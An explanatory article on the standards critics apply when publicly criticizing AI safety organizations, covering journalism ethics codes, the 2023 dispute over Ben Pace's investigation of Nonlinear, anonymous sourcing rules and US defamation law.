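# Standards for Public Critiques of AI Safety Organizations

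## Who criticizes AI safety organizations, and what journalism asks of a critic

AI safety is the field of research and policy that tries to keep advanced artificial intelligence from causing serious harm through misuse, accidents, or capable systems pursuing goals their developers never intended. A fairly small set of institutions does most of this work, and people inside and outside the field publish evaluations of those institutions' work and conduct. A critique is a published evaluation that could materially damage the reputation of an organization or its staff. Its subject is the organization or person it concerns. Nobody has settled how critics should write critiques. Journalists have had written codes of ethics for about a century, and much of the argument over AI safety critiques is about how far an unpaid contributor to a website should follow them.

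### The organizations and their critics

The term "AI safety organization" covers nonprofits that do research, train researchers or campaign for regulation, such as the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley. It also covers funders, of which Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) is the best known, and evaluators such as METR, which test AI models for dangerous abilities. It includes AI companies like Anthropic and OpenAI when a critic judges them on their safety claims. A large company has lawyers and a press office, while a nonprofit with a few staff may depend on one or two grants that a single damaging post can put at risk.

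Many people at the nonprofits and funders came to the field through effective altruism, a movement that tries to use evidence and argument to work out how to do the most good. Its members hold much of their public discussion on the EA Forum. LessWrong, an older site about reasoning and artificial intelligence, has an overlapping readership. Most critiques from within the field appear on one of these two sites. On both, registered users can post, comment, and vote posts and comments up or down. The votes add up to a score called karma, and a post's karma and age determine how prominently the site displays it. Votes from users who have earned more karma count for more. Readers can vote separately on a comment's quality and on whether they agree with it.

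No editor checks the facts before a post goes up. The EA Forum's moderators hide posts or ban users for hostility, rudeness or going off topic, and they deliberately leave weak criticism to voters and commenters. This works better than a newspaper in one respect, because the subject of a post can reply on the same page within minutes. But many people read a post on its first day and never return, so they miss a rebuttal posted in the comments two days later.

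Colleagues are only some of the critics. Groups of contributors sometimes publish under a shared name, as the account ConcernedEAs did. Watchdogs, which regularly monitor and report on other organizations, follow the AI companies in particular. Reporters took a much closer interest in effective altruism after the November 2022 collapse of FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange whose founder was one of the movement's major donors. Political opponents object to the regulation that many AI safety organizations favor, and they tend to treat the field's shared funding as evidence of a lobbying campaign. Colleagues know the most about the organizations they criticize, but they often have a great deal to fear from them, while reporters and political opponents usually have little.

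### Why colleagues seldom write critiques

In early 2023, Ozzie Gooen, who runs a small research nonprofit and has also worked on grantmaking, went through pairs of people and groups in effective altruism, considering who finds it uncomfortable to criticize whom. Gooen concluded that people are comfortable criticizing global health charities. When the charity evaluator GiveWell started, its staff were not friends with the people whose charities they assessed. Even in global health, evaluators write mostly about the best charities, partly because donors have no use for a ranking of mediocre ones and partly, Gooen suspected, because publishing one would cause animosity.

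Gooen saw little public evaluation of organizations in AI safety and other work on the long-term future. The people competent to do it attend the same conferences as the people they would be evaluating. One forum user published strong yearly reviews of the field, but these mostly highlighted good work and contained little negative feedback. Frank argument about research directions and strategy was common, however.

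Funders make people even more nervous. There are few of them, they tend to agree with one another, and Gooen thought this might stay true for decades, so upsetting one "can feel like a lifetime ban" from the movement's senior jobs. Gooen was nervous despite knowing many of the funders personally. Gooen's example of an employee with a complaint about management suggests why. The employee gains almost nothing personally by raising it. Even if the chance that the manager resents it is only about 3%, silence is the sensible choice, however kind the manager seems, because a resentful manager can hide the dislike and act on it later without the employee ever finding out.

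Funders, too, hardly ever say in public that a project is bad. They just decline to fund it, so outsiders learn very little. When leaders do answer a critic, they look as if they are bullying someone weaker. Gooen called it "catastrophic for trust building" that people with power struggle to respond in public but can respond very effectively in secret.

If this is roughly right, the best-informed critics have the most to lose and mostly keep quiet. Those who publish are more often newcomers, outsiders, or anonymous authors, and they are less likely to have the details right. A run of poor critiques, or a lack of any critiques, is therefore weak evidence that an organization is sound.

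Gooen's analysis relies on anecdote, introspection, management books and some hasty polls of Twitter followers that Gooen described as obviously biased. None of these measures how many critiques go unwritten. Readers who responded reported quite different experiences. One academic whose blog attacks effective altruism described regular invitations to speak at the movement's events and more openness there than in other intellectual communities, but admitted to having been frightened at times. Another critic, who works within the movement, found every such piece stressful to write. This critic plausibly explained the disagreement by suggesting that people who control money hear objections from those who already mostly agree with them, and conclude that everybody feels free to object. The two accounts are compatible, since the field may treat critics who need its grants differently from those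 who don't.

Other readers doubted that discomfort explains so much, since a manager who can dismiss an employee has no reason to criticize that employee in public, comfortable or not. Gooen answered that plenty of managers cannot easily dismiss anyone, and that nobody can dismiss a former employee who is posting falsehoods. Another reader thought the problem in AI safety was indifference, and pointed to a qualified machine learning researcher whose series of posts criticizing a central argument in the field had received only one or two thoughtful comments. Gooen accepted that there were other bottlenecks, including the amount of time a careful evaluation takes.

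Funders have used prize contests to encourage criticism. The obvious objections are that the judges come from the movement, only the winners get paid, and an outside critic may see the contest as recruitment. Gooen thought one such contest worthwhile but observed that many of the winning entries were ordinary research and that uncomfortable subjects still got little attention. Such contests are much more likely to find a mistake in a cost estimate than to expose a director who mistreats staff.

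### Disagreement with research, and allegations of misconduct

These two sorts of criticism place very different demands on a writer. When a critic argues that a published experiment does not support its conclusion, anyone can read the experiment, and researchers expect such challenges when they publish. If the critic has misunderstood it, the researchers can say so, and other readers who misunderstood it the same way learn from the exchange.

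A critic who alleges misconduct, for instance that a director deceived donors or punished an employee for complaining, ought to do more checking before publication than one who disputes a research paper. The evidence for misconduct is usually private messages, memories and the word of people who were present. Readers cannot inspect most of this, so they have to rely on the critic's care in gathering it. A mistake can also do more harm, because a researcher whose paper is refuted can write a better one, while somebody wrongly accused of dishonesty may lose a job and still be suspected after the accusation is retracted.

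Some members of the community go further and want critics to address only ideas and actions, never people. That rule would protect feelings, but it would leave out much of what donors and job applicants most need to know, such as whether they can trust a director.

Disagreement with research can overlap with critique of an organization. Suppose an evaluator publishes an estimate of how much good a charity does per dollar, and a critic redoes the arithmetic and gets a far lower figure. This is disagreement with research, because everything in dispute has been published. But the evaluator may take it as an attack on its competence, and the charity may lose its funding. The new figure could well damage reputations, so it is also a critique, though it alleges no wrongdoing and any reader can check it. How easily readers can check a claim seems a better guide to how much care the critic should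 take than how much distress it causes.

### The journalists' code

The Society of Professional Journalists (SPJ), an American association with several thousand members, maintains the code of ethics that American journalists cite most often. SPJ adopted its first version in 1926. In October 2026 its members approved the sixth revision, with 93% in favor, according to SPJ Colorado Pro Chapter's *SPJ revises its Code of Ethics as journalism faces new challenges* (2026). The revision keeps the code's four organizing principles: Seek Truth and Report It, Minimize Harm, Act Independently, and Be Accountable and Transparent. It addresses verification, the transparency of sources, and fairness in reporting on allegations, among other topics. Five practices that follow from these principles matter most for critiques. The clauses quoted for them come from the 2014 version, which was in force when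 most of the well-known critiques of AI safety organizations appeared.

Sourcing concerns where a claim comes from and how the writer checked it. Under the 2014 text of the Society of Professional Journalists' *Code* (2024), journalists should verify information before releasing it, use original sources where they can, and identify those sources clearly. An anonymous source is a person whose identity the author knows but does not publish. The code reserves anonymity for people who may face "danger, retribution or other harm" and who have information the journalist cannot get elsewhere, and it says journalists should explain to readers why they granted it. Corroboration is support for a claim from evidence that does not derive from the same original source, so three former employees who all heard a story from a fourth do not corroborate it.

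The right of reply means putting allegations to the subject before publication, allowing time to answer, and reporting the answer. SPJ said journalists should "diligently seek subjects of news coverage" so that they can respond to criticism or allegations of wrongdoing. The clause does not specify a number of days. Advance notice is a lighter practice in which the critic tells the subject that a critique is coming but does not promise to discuss or change it.

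Proportionality means matching a critique's wording, prominence and detail to the strength of its evidence and the importance of the matter. The idea belongs under Minimize Harm in SPJ's 2014 code, although the code doesn't use the word. SPJ also warned against oversimplifying when "promoting, previewing or summarizing a story". On a forum, that applies to the title and opening summary, which are all that many people read.

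Disclosure of interests means telling readers about the money, jobs, friendships or rivalries that might sway the critic. Under the principle "Act Independently," journalists should avoid conflicts of interest and disclose any they cannot avoid. Conflicts are often unavoidable in a field this small, so critics have to rely on disclosure. Someone who knows an organization well enough to criticize it may well have worked there, applied there, or competed with it for a grant.

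A correction is a visible, dated change to a published claim that tells readers what was wrong. Under the Society of Professional Journalists' 2014 *SPJ Code of Ethics*, journalists should acknowledge mistakes, correct them "promptly and prominently", and explain the correction clearly. Quietly editing a post, which forum software makes easy, does not meet that standard.

### Whether an unpaid critic owes a journalist's duties

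One side of the dispute holds that anyone who publishes damaging claims takes on these duties, whatever they call themselves, because a false accusation does the same damage whether or not its author was paid to write it. SPJ's leaders take this view. In the Columbia Journalism Review's *Revising the Ethics Code* (2026), Chris Vaccaro, then SPJ's president, said that the code "could apply to everybody creating content". Chris Roberts, who helped lead the revision, spoke of "standards that should be standards, regardless of whether you call yourself a journalist" in an Associated Press report published by The Free Speech Center, *For a century, journalists have had a voluntary ethics code* (2026). In 2014 SPJ had told journalists that speed and format do not excuse inaccuracy, and the draft revision it put to its members added that they do not excuse unfairness either. Some watchdogs have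 already committed to SPJ's code. In POGO's *Journalism Ethics Policy*, the investigative arm of POGO, a nonprofit that monitors the US government, agrees to abide by it.

Opponents of such duties argue that they would silence unpaid critics. Contacting a subject, waiting for an answer and working through it takes time that a volunteer may not have. The EA Forum's moderators encourage contact in almost all cases but make an exception where it would stop the critic from publishing. Opponents reply that the exception is useless because a critic who invokes it looks lazy, and the critics it was meant to protect never publish, so nobody hears their complaints. They also fear endless argument about procedure. Without an agreed minimum, even a careful critic can face a dispute over whether they took the right steps, while the substance goes undiscussed. Some see this in the dispute over Nonlinear,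 a small nonprofit that a 2023 post accused of mistreating employees and that contests the accusations.

Liz Kelly Nelson, whose organization supports independent creator journalists, raises a different objection. She told CJR that she was unsure how relevant the code still is, given that audiences have left institutional media because they don't trust it. That is a reason to doubt SPJ's authority, but little reason to doubt that writers should verify an accusation before making it.

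SPJ's code is voluntary, and SPJ neither enforces it nor uses it to decide who is a journalist, so the practical question is what readers should expect of a critic before believing one. Working outside a newsroom does not answer that question, because SPJ means its code for freelance and self-employed journalists too. The Free Speech Center cites a Pew study in which they made up a third of journalists in 2023. The more important difference, which Gooen's analysis brings out, is that critics inside AI safety frequently need their subject's goodwill to get their next job, while reporters rarely do. For these critics, contacting the subject before publication takes time and also gives a more powerful party warning and a chance to apply pressure.

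The objection is much weaker against the other practices. Disclosing a past job application to the organization takes a sentence, correcting an error takes a few minutes, and moderate wording takes no extra time. Checking a serious accusation can take weeks, but a critic can do much of it without alerting the subject. The two sides mainly disagree about whether critics should have to contact the subject before publication. The case for requiring contact is strongest when the critic alleges misconduct and has nothing to fear from the subject, and weakest when the critic is a former employee describing what they saw.

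## The 2023 investigation of Nonlinear

Ben Pace's critique of Nonlinear, the most debated in the field, falls between those two situations. Pace did not depend on Nonlinear for a job or a grant, but his main sources were two former employees who were afraid of it. Kat Woods and Emerson Spartz founded the nonprofit in 2021. It ran small projects, including essay prizes, a podcast of forum posts read aloud, and emergency grants for charities that lost their funding when FTX collapsed. Spartz paid for most of this with money he had made from websites. The founders and Spartz's brother traveled the world together, staying in rented houses, and for part of 2022 two employees lived and traveled with them. Published accounts refer to these employees by the pseudonyms Alice and Chloe.

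### Six months of interviews

Pace worked for Lightcone Infrastructure, the nonprofit that runs LessWrong, and managed a shared office that people in the field could apply to visit. When Woods applied in early 2023, her references were positive, but someone else told Pace about former employees who felt taken advantage of over pay and were too frightened to come forward. He allowed the visit because he thought people could easily abuse a system that banned visitors over vague anonymous complaints.

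On March 7, during the visit, a second person came to Pace with similar concerns. He drafted a one-paragraph warning for the office's chat channel, which *Closing Notes on Nonlinear Investigation* (2023) reproduces. He wrote that he could not vouch for the reports but thought it more likely than not that something seriously bad had happened. His informant asked him not to post it, for fear of reprisals against the former employees. Similar objections arose at almost every later step. Alice and Chloe expected that a mild post would anger Nonlinear without moving anyone else to act, so they wanted accusations too strong for readers to ignore. This was understandable, but it meant that the people supplying the evidence would accept publication only if the case looked serious, and Pace had not yet put that case to the founders.

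In the post, Pace put his own time at 100 to 200 hours. In *Closing Notes*, he put it at about 320 hours over six months. Oliver Habryka, who leads Lightcone, later estimated that all its staff and outside helpers together spent somewhat more than 1,000 hours. Pace spent over 30 of his hours on calls with 10 to 15 people who had dealt with the founders, and he promised most of them strict confidentiality.

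He told readers at the top of the post that much of it came from a search for negative information about the founders, and that he had not tried to give a balanced picture. He suggested that readers first imagine the worst credible things a determined search would find about an ordinary organization, then change their opinion of Nonlinear only to the extent that his findings were worse or better than that. Two former employees who were unhappy about their pay, for instance, should change a reader's opinion very little. This is sound advice about selective evidence, but it works only if the findings are true, because readers cannot adjust for errors they don't know about.

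### The last week before publication

Pace finished a first draft on June 15 and, after several rounds of editing, got written consent from Alice and Chloe on August 30. According to his EA Forum comments (*All of Ben Pace's Comments + Replies*), he didn't tell Nonlinear about the planned post until that Friday. He published the post less than a week later.

*Effective Aspersions* (2023), by the pseudonymous writer TracingWoodgrains, reconstructs the days before the post was published. About 60 hours before publication, Pace spent three hours on a call with the founders about a long list of allegations. They told him some were exaggerated and others invented, and asked for a week to compile their evidence. Pace and Habryka refused. The founders' messages grew more urgent, and Spartz finally wrote that Nonlinear would sue both Lightcone and Pace personally for libel if the post was published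 as it stood.

The day before publication, Spencer Greenberg, a longtime member of the community, obtained a draft and warned that it contained errors. Pace fixed some of them, such as the inclusion of bad employee reviews of Spartz's earlier company that dated from after Spartz stopped running it. Two hours before the deadline, Greenberg sent message records that contradicted another claim, but Lightcone decided it was too late to change it.

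Pace published the post on schedule in the first week of September 2023. He included a paraphrase of the founders' answers and reported that Spartz had called it a "Good summary!" Nonlinear later protested that Pace had left out the rest of the message, in which Spartz said that some points still needed clarifying and that the draft contained dozens of false claims. The founders said that, as a result, readers condemned them for things they had supposedly admitted.

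Pace also disclosed in the post that he would pay Alice and Chloe $5,000 each from his own money, in return for their time and courage, and he did so after publishing it. Most mainstream American newspapers ban payments to sources because they create conflicts of interest, as TracingWoodgrains pointed out, although more European outlets are willing to pay. Nonlinear complained about the effect on Pace himself, saying he would find it hard to admit that he had wasted six months and $10,000. When a commenter asked about personal ties, Pace said that he had not heard of either source before Woods named them to him, but that he had a fairly strong connection to Chloe through someone they both knew.

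Within days Chloe posted her own account of working at Nonlinear, and Nonlinear said it disputed 85 of Pace's claims. On September 15 Pace said he had finished investigating. Nonlinear published its full reply on December 12. With its appendix of contracts, interview transcripts, screenshots and payment records, the reply runs to more than 70,000 words. The founders also used private information about Alice's health to cast doubt on her account.

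### Four disputed claims

Nonlinear defended itself partly by describing Alice and Chloe as two unhappy employees out of 21. Pace had counted about four remote interns, one remote employee and the two who traveled with the founders. TracingWoodgrains accepted Nonlinear's figure. Ozy Brennan, a blogger who read all of Nonlinear's reply and published a long review of it, counted at least 12 to 14 people, including interns but excluding the founders and Spartz's brother. Pace told Brennan he thought Nonlinear had padded its list with short-term contractors and volunteers. Brennan did not side with either of them, because the answer depends on who counts as an employee.

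Pace had also written, incorrectly, that Alice was the only person to go through Nonlinear's program for starting new charities. Nonlinear's own figures conflict, though. It mentioned six other people in its reply, while Woods told Brennan there were five in all, including Alice. The larger staff count weakens Pace's description of a consistent pattern of behavior, particularly since Nonlinear says he spoke to nobody who had joined after Alice and Chloe left. It is much weaker evidence about life in the founders' house, the subject of most of the post.

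Pace wrote that Nonlinear had verbally agreed to give Chloe a package worth about $75,000 a year, but paid her only $1,000 a month and covered her rent, groceries and travel. Nonlinear produced a written contract for $1,000 a month plus expenses, and recordings of her job interviews. TracingWoodgrains concluded that Chloe had no serious grounds to complain about her salary, and Brennan agreed that Chloe and Alice had accepted the arrangement and weren't surprised by it.

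Nonlinear valued the compensation package at about $70,000 a year. Brennan reviewed Nonlinear's accounts and found that a quarter of its spending on Chloe went on things she needed for the job, such as flights, a car, a laptop and a phone, and a third went on rent. The columns in the accounts did not add up, and the total for Alice included rent for rooms she wasn't staying in at the time. Even TracingWoodgrains, who sided with Nonlinear on most of the facts, thought it was a mistake to count benefits as salary, a distinction learned in the Air Force. Brennan suspected that the arrangement broke minimum-wage and tax laws, but noted that this was not a lawyer's opinion.

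The documents did not even settle whether Nonlinear paid Alice on time. TracingWoodgrains took the payment records as proof that parts of her complaint about waiting for her salary were false. Brennan noticed in Nonlinear's screenshots that Alice's April stipend arrived in mid-June and her May stipend in July, though the payment system may have caused the April delay.

The drug claim was among those that alarmed readers most. Pace wrote that a founder asked Alice to bring "a variety of illegal drugs across the border", some recreational and some for productivity. Nonlinear answered with screenshots of a request to pick up ADHD medication at a pharmacy in Mexico. It called this legal medicine and said it had told Pace so before he published. TracingWoodgrains thought that Pace's wording brought to mind cartels and back-alley deals, and that an accurate description would have had far less impact.

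Brennan drew almost the opposite conclusion from the same evidence. The drugs were Adderall and Ritalin, which US law strictly controls, and carrying them into the country without a prescription is a felony even for someone who bought them legally abroad. On that reading, Nonlinear's own defense included evidence that a founder had asked an employee to commit a felony, probably without knowing it was one. It remains unclear whether anyone also asked Alice for recreational drugs. Pace reported that someone did, while Nonlinear says the request was for medicine. Brennan thought a recreational request was fairly likely but less well supported. Pace's word "illegal" therefore seems to have been correct, but it misled many readers because he did not say which drugs he meant.

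The fourth claim concerned a few days when Alice was ill with covid abroad. Pace wrote that nobody in the house would go out for vegan food, so she barely ate for two days. Nonlinear's chat records show that Woods, who was also ill, went to a local store and brought back mashed potatoes, and that the house had some other vegan food. TracingWoodgrains called the claim that nobody would go out unambiguously false and said Pace had enough information to know this before he published. Brennan thought the claim that Alice barely ate held up, since she seems to have eaten only the potatoes and a light breakfast between dinner one day and dinner two days later. Alice and the founders still disagree about whether she ever received a vegan burger.

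### The case for waiting

TracingWoodgrains first heard of Nonlinear on December 13, the day after its reply appeared, and so read the two accounts together, while most forum users had read them three months apart. The essay opens with an imaginary New York Times exposé of effective altruism. In it, reporters spend months looking only for damaging material and pay hostile sources. They contact the movement's leaders a few days before the deadline and refuse to give them more time. TracingWoodgrains argued that forum users would be furious, yet most of them had praised Pace for doing the same.

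Most of the alarming events took place with only five people present: Alice, Chloe, the two founders and Spartz's brother. TracingWoodgrains's more important argument is that talking to everyone else, for however long, does very little to check what happened among those five. Lightcone put in about a thousand hours and spent three of them talking with three of the five. The essay also quotes the journalists' code on accuracy and proposes that writers are not ready to publish if they have good reason to expect material facts that contradict their story.

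Pace had described the post as one-sided and attached degrees of confidence to his main conclusions. TracingWoodgrains gave him little credit for that, arguing that readers took the warning as a sign of honesty and then believed the contents. The founders had threatened to sue because they thought they were about to be libeled and could prove it. A writer who repeats a false accusation can be liable even after naming its source. On this view, the threat should have made Lightcone more careful, but most forum users took it as further proof of the founders' bad character.

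Habryka replied that under such a standard they could never have published, and told TracingWoodgrains to ask any experienced investigative reporter. After each had recorded what answer they expected, the two wrote a hypothetical together. A writer has spent six months and hundreds of hours on an exposé of a group. The sources fear retribution, readers could realistically identify them, and they have asked to know the publication date in advance. Seven days before that date, the writer informs the group, which says several points are false and libelous, asks for another week, and eventually threatens to sue. In the final hours, somebody close to the story sends evidence that counts against one statement but doesn't disprove it. Should the writer publish or delay?

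Three journalists answered, none of whom knew about the real case. Katie Herzog would delay, and said that accuracy was "paramount" with or without a legal threat. Jesse Singal thought it depended on how well the group could back up its denials. He would press them hard for specifics, which he thought they should be able to supply quickly, and would not let them put off a damaging article indefinitely. Helen Lewis of The Atlantic thought the original mistake was promising a date. She might warn a source once she had decided to publish, but would be very wary of agreeing on a date beforehand, and would not publish a story she wasn't happy with to meet a deadline. She considered the extra week a judgment call, since people sometimes use the time to get their own version out first.

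None of the three respondents told the writer to go ahead as planned. But three is a very small number, and two of them, Herzog and Singal, employ TracingWoodgrains, although they did not know the real story when they replied. The hypothetical also differs from the facts in Lightcone's favor on at least two points, because it gives the group under investigation a full seven days' notice and leaves out the payments to sources. Singal's answer is the most useful to a working critic because it gives Pace an option besides accepting or refusing the founders' request.

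### The defense of publishing on schedule

Pace says he notified Nonlinear late because many of the people he talked to were afraid, and he believed he could get the evidence only by promising to keep the planned post from Nonlinear while he gathered it. Alice and Chloe expected the founders to contact their employers, recommend firing them, and spread damaging stories privately. In *Closing Notes*, Pace added that four interviewees spoke to him only on the condition that he not share what they said with the Community Health team, the part of the Centre for Effective Altruism that takes complaints about people and organizations in the movement.

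The two former employees had already taken their complaints to the Centre. Chana, a manager on the Community Health team, wrote after Pace's post that the team does not see pursuing justice as its mission. The team rarely publishes what it finds, and one main reason is the time this takes. This gives some support to Pace's belief that nobody else was going to tell prospective employees what he had heard.

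It is much harder to say whether his sources were right to be afraid. Pace published messages that Woods sent to Alice after Alice left Nonlinear, which he read as threats. Nonlinear says Woods warned Alice that if she didn't stop spreading falsehoods, Woods would have to defend herself by telling what she knew, and that this would end Alice's career. It also says that both former employees had criticized it around the community for a year and a half and that it never retaliated. Brennan thought about the question at length but gave up because he had become confused about what "retaliation" means.

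Habryka opposed waiting the extra week. He argued that sources are most exposed while the subject has a draft and the public does not, because they cannot yet show a worried employer or friend a public post that explains why someone is pressuring them. The threat to sue looked to him like an attempt at intimidation. He expected a week's delay to take up about 40 hours of Lightcone's working time, since it is hard to concentrate on anything else while people are lobbying you. He also thought that requests to wait a week, or to show the subject a draft, sound reasonable one at a time but together stop most people from publishing anything. He had kept quiet about his suspicions of FTX before it collapsed, and he counts this among the worst mistakes of his career.

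Forty more hours would have been a small addition to a project that had already taken a thousand. The threat to sue can't explain the refusal, because the founders asked for the week before they made the threat. Habryka also said he learned almost nothing from the founders' denials, because they would have denied the accusations whether or not they were true. That is right about bare denials, but the founders were offering documents.

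Habryka's point about how long the sources were exposed is better. A forum user asked how a second week could put the sources at greater risk when Nonlinear already knew about the post, and Habryka answered that every such week is dangerous. If so, he had a reason to keep the total notice short, but Lightcone could still have spent the days it had on checking. Another suggestion was to let Nonlinear prepare a statement for release alongside the post. Habryka replied that Spartz's email ruled this out because Spartz was demanding changes to the post itself.

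### How opinion moved afterwards

At first, readers mostly sided with Lightcone. Nathan Young, a forum user who often runs polls, asked whether it had been right not to delay, and a plurality of voters agreed with the decision, according to TracingWoodgrains, who gives no figures. A poll of a thread's readers is a poor measure of a community's opinion, and a plurality may be well under half. Habryka's comment defending the decision also received far more support than Greenberg's warnings about errors. Young later changed his mind after reading TracingWoodgrains' essay, and wrote in *Nathan Young's Shortform* that Pace's post was "likely an error".

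Brennan criticized both sides but was harder on Nonlinear. Pace had made at least three factual errors, which Brennan considered typical of a first attempt at investigative journalism. Woods, however, had repeatedly put quotation marks around her own paraphrases of Pace and Chloe, usually making their words sound more extreme. She once attributed to Chloe an opinion about the founders' attitude to paperwork that was Pace's own, formed after talking to many people. Brennan also considered it unacceptable to answer criticism by revealing private facts about Alice's health.

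Brennan found that the two sides mostly agreed about what had happened but disagreed about whether it was bad. Alice and Chloe were the founders' employees, friends, housemates and pupils all at once. Chloe cleaned the house and arranged the group's trips, and because she was also supposed to be a friend, Nonlinear counted the trips as a perk of the job. When Alice worried about money, one of the people paying her reassured her that this was only anxiety. Brennan did not think the founders were evil and did not want the movement to expel them completely. But the review calls them "hilariously ill-suited" to mentoring young people, advises inexperienced people not to work for them, and recommends against letting them promote Nonlinear at the movement's conferences or on its main job board.

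Some commenters on Brennan's review did not accept this. One objected that it rested on the experience of a small minority and that nobody had tried to measure the good Nonlinear did. Another had found a year of coaching from Woods very helpful. Jeff Kaufman, who has written about how critics should approach the organizations they criticize, agreed with Brennan that Nonlinear had treated the two employees poorly. He was glad Lightcone had gathered the information, but thought its rushed checking was unfair to Nonlinear and may have made the whole effort do more harm than good.

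TracingWoodgrains had called for the community to declare a mistrial and for Lightcone to retract the post and apologize publicly. Kaufman seems right to have rejected this. After a mistrial, a court can retry the case with a new jury, but forum readers cannot forget what they have read, and someone considering a job at Nonlinear still has to decide whether to take it.

Pace listed his changes at the end of the post, and made three fairly minor ones in its first week. He corrected the date when Alice began working for Nonlinear, but when Brennan wrote, the post still said Chloe left in July, while Woods says she left in June. In December, Pace said that he was investigating the two or three claims that Nonlinear's reply most contradicted and would publish the results. Almost a year and a half after writing *Effective Aspersions*, TracingWoodgrains reviewed it and stood by all of it, noting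 that the further reply Lightcone had said it was working on never came. Nonlinear announced in December 2023 that it had decided not to sue because it thought a lawsuit would make an AI catastrophe more likely, which removed the prospect of a court examining the evidence.

### What more checking would have caught

Pace could have found several of the errors without telling Nonlinear about an exposé. Asking how many people had worked there, or how many had gone through its charity program, would not have exposed any source. He had been in touch with Woods since March, and former interns could also have told him.

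Correcting other mistakes would have required only a few of the founders' documents. These mistakes included the missing context about Chloe's contract and a statement that she risked jail by driving without a license in Puerto Rico, when the penalty, according to Brennan, was a $50 fine. Pace also wrote that the employees were "not able to live apart" from the founders, although Alice had spent weeks staying elsewhere. He seems to have meant that Nonlinear would not pay for separate accommodation, which Woods doesn't dispute, and a single exchange of messages would have cleared that up. Pace would probably also have changed the wording about drugs if he had seen the pharmacy messages.

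Nonlinear asked for one week and then took three months to publish its full reply, so Lightcone had some reason to fear that one delay would lead to another. Singal's approach handles this problem fairly well. Pace could have picked the five or six most damaging claims and given the founders two days to send their evidence on each. Sending a contract or a few screenshots takes minutes, and a failure to send them would have been informative.

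In the discussion of Brennan's review, Kaufman proposed that critics commit in advance to publishing even if their sources withdraw, so that the subject has less reason to pressure those sources. Another commenter pointed out that under American law, a writer who publishes after a source has retracted is in a weaker position if the subject sues, so a subject who is prepared to go to court still has a motive to apply pressure. The kind of commitment also matters, since Lightcone committed to a date and then used it as a reason not to look at evidence.

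Better checking would have done little to resolve the disagreements that remain. Whether room, board and travel make up for a very small salary, or whether anyone should live with their employer, could not be settled with documents. Some of the disputed conversations left no record, and the participants remember them differently. Most of Brennan's criticisms of Nonlinear rest on facts that the founders accept, so a corrected post would probably have been shorter and less lurid but still have put off many job applicants. An extra week would not have established whether Alice and Chloe were right to be afraid, because that depended on what the founders would have done if the complaints had stayed private, which nobody could find out after publication.

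## Anonymous sources and anonymous authors

In the Nonlinear post, Pace relied on two pseudonymous former employees, but he knew who they were and signed the post, so readers who later found mistakes could ask him to explain them. A named author normally vouches for information from an anonymous source, but when an anonymous author relays an accusation, nobody known to readers vouches for it.

Newspapers publish unsigned work too. The Economist prints most of its articles without bylines, and in 2018 The New York Times ran an opinion piece by an unnamed senior official in the Trump administration. In both cases editors knew who the writer was, and the publication answered for the text. A new forum account has no editor or publisher behind it. A long-standing pseudonym falls in between. A careless essay by TracingWoodgrains, for example, would have discredited the writer's earlier work.

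### What newsrooms require

Large news organizations have fairly similar written rules for anonymous sources. The Associated Press (AP 2024) asks its staff to get information on the record whenever possible. It allows anonymous material only if it is information rather than opinion or speculation, and the source won't provide it on any other terms. AP's *When is it OK to use anonymous sources* adds that the material must be vital to the story. Under its 2004 policy, The New York Times refuses anonymity to people who use it as cover for a personal or partisan attack. Under these rules, a critic could use an unnamed employee's statement that a director dismissed three people without notice, but not the same employee's opinion that the director has poor judgment.

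Newsrooms also require an editor or manager to check a reporter's use of anonymous sources. At the Associated Press, a news manager must learn the source's identity, vet the information and keep the name confidential. The Times requires at least one editor to know the source's identity, and since 2016 a top editor has had to approve any story whose main point rests entirely on anonymous sources. Reuters wants a supervisor to approve any story that depends on a single anonymous source. These rules bring in someone who has not spent months talking to the source and can ask how the source knows. Pace's colleagues at Lightcone knew a lot about his evidence, but they lacked that distance because they had helped to gather it.

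Reporters who grant anonymity have to tell readers as much about the source as they safely can. AP wants a description specific enough to establish the source's credibility, such as "top White House aides", along with the source's motive when relevant. If a story depends on leaked documents, the reporter must describe, as far as possible, how they were obtained. Reuters forbids its reporters to write "sources" when they have only one. These rules are harder to follow in AI safety than in Washington. Thousands of people work in the White House and the agencies around it, whereas "a former research engineer" at a nonprofit of 15 people might be one of two or three. A critic who protects the source with a vaguer description gives readers less basis for judging the source's credibility.

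The Associated Press normally requires more than one source when the sources are anonymous, and holds the story while reporters look for another. It makes an exception for an authoritative figure whose information is so detailed that nobody could doubt it. Reuters normally expects two or three sources. Having several sources is useful only if they learned the information independently.

### What a second source adds

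Suppose a critic thinks there is a 10% chance that a nonprofit misled a donor. A former employee then says that it did. The critic judges that the employee would be five times as likely to say so if it were true as if it were false. A 10% chance is odds of 1 to 9. The critic multiplies those odds by 5 and gets 5 to 9, a probability of about 36%.

If a second employee saw the events separately and gives an equally good report, the odds go up by another factor of 5, to 25 to 9, or about 74%. But if the second employee only heard the story from the first, the critic would have received the second report whether or not the story was true, so the probability stays at about 36%.

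Real cases usually fall between these two. Two employees may have attended the same meeting and then spent a year discussing it, so each now remembers some of what the other said. If the critic gives the second account a factor of only 1.5, the probability rises to about 45%. The factor also depends on how the critic found the source. A critic who interviewed 40 people and quoted the only one who complained has learned much less than a critic who interviewed one person and heard a complaint.

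Even with two fully independent reports, there is roughly a one in four chance that the accusation is false, which is high for a claim that could end someone's career. A third report would lower that chance to about 7%. A document such as a contract can be stronger evidence than any one of these reports, since few people forge contracts.

Anonymity makes it much harder for readers to judge how many independent sources support a claim, because they cannot tell whether two unnamed people are friends, or even whether they are two people. Repetition can also make a single story sound like many. *Effective Aspersions* recounts how the two former Nonlinear employees told many people in the community about their complaints, starting in mid-2022, and how someone anonymously posted a vague version of them that November. A person who heard the complaints from four acquaintances and read the post might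 have felt nearly certain they were true, though all five reports could have come from the same two people.

### Repeating an accusation under American law

Under American law, a person who repeats a defamatory statement is generally as liable for it as the person who first made it. If a critic writes that "a former employee says" the director stole money, and the director did not, it is no defense that the employee really said so. There are exceptions for fair and accurate reports of court cases and other official proceedings. Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act also protects a website from liability for what its users post. It would usually cover the EA Forum, but not a critic who writes up a source's accusations in their own words.

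Public officials and public figures who sue for defamation must show "actual malice", meaning that the writer knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was true. Private individuals usually need to show only that the writer was negligent. The chief executive of a famous AI company is almost certainly a public figure, while a junior employee of a small nonprofit probably isn't.

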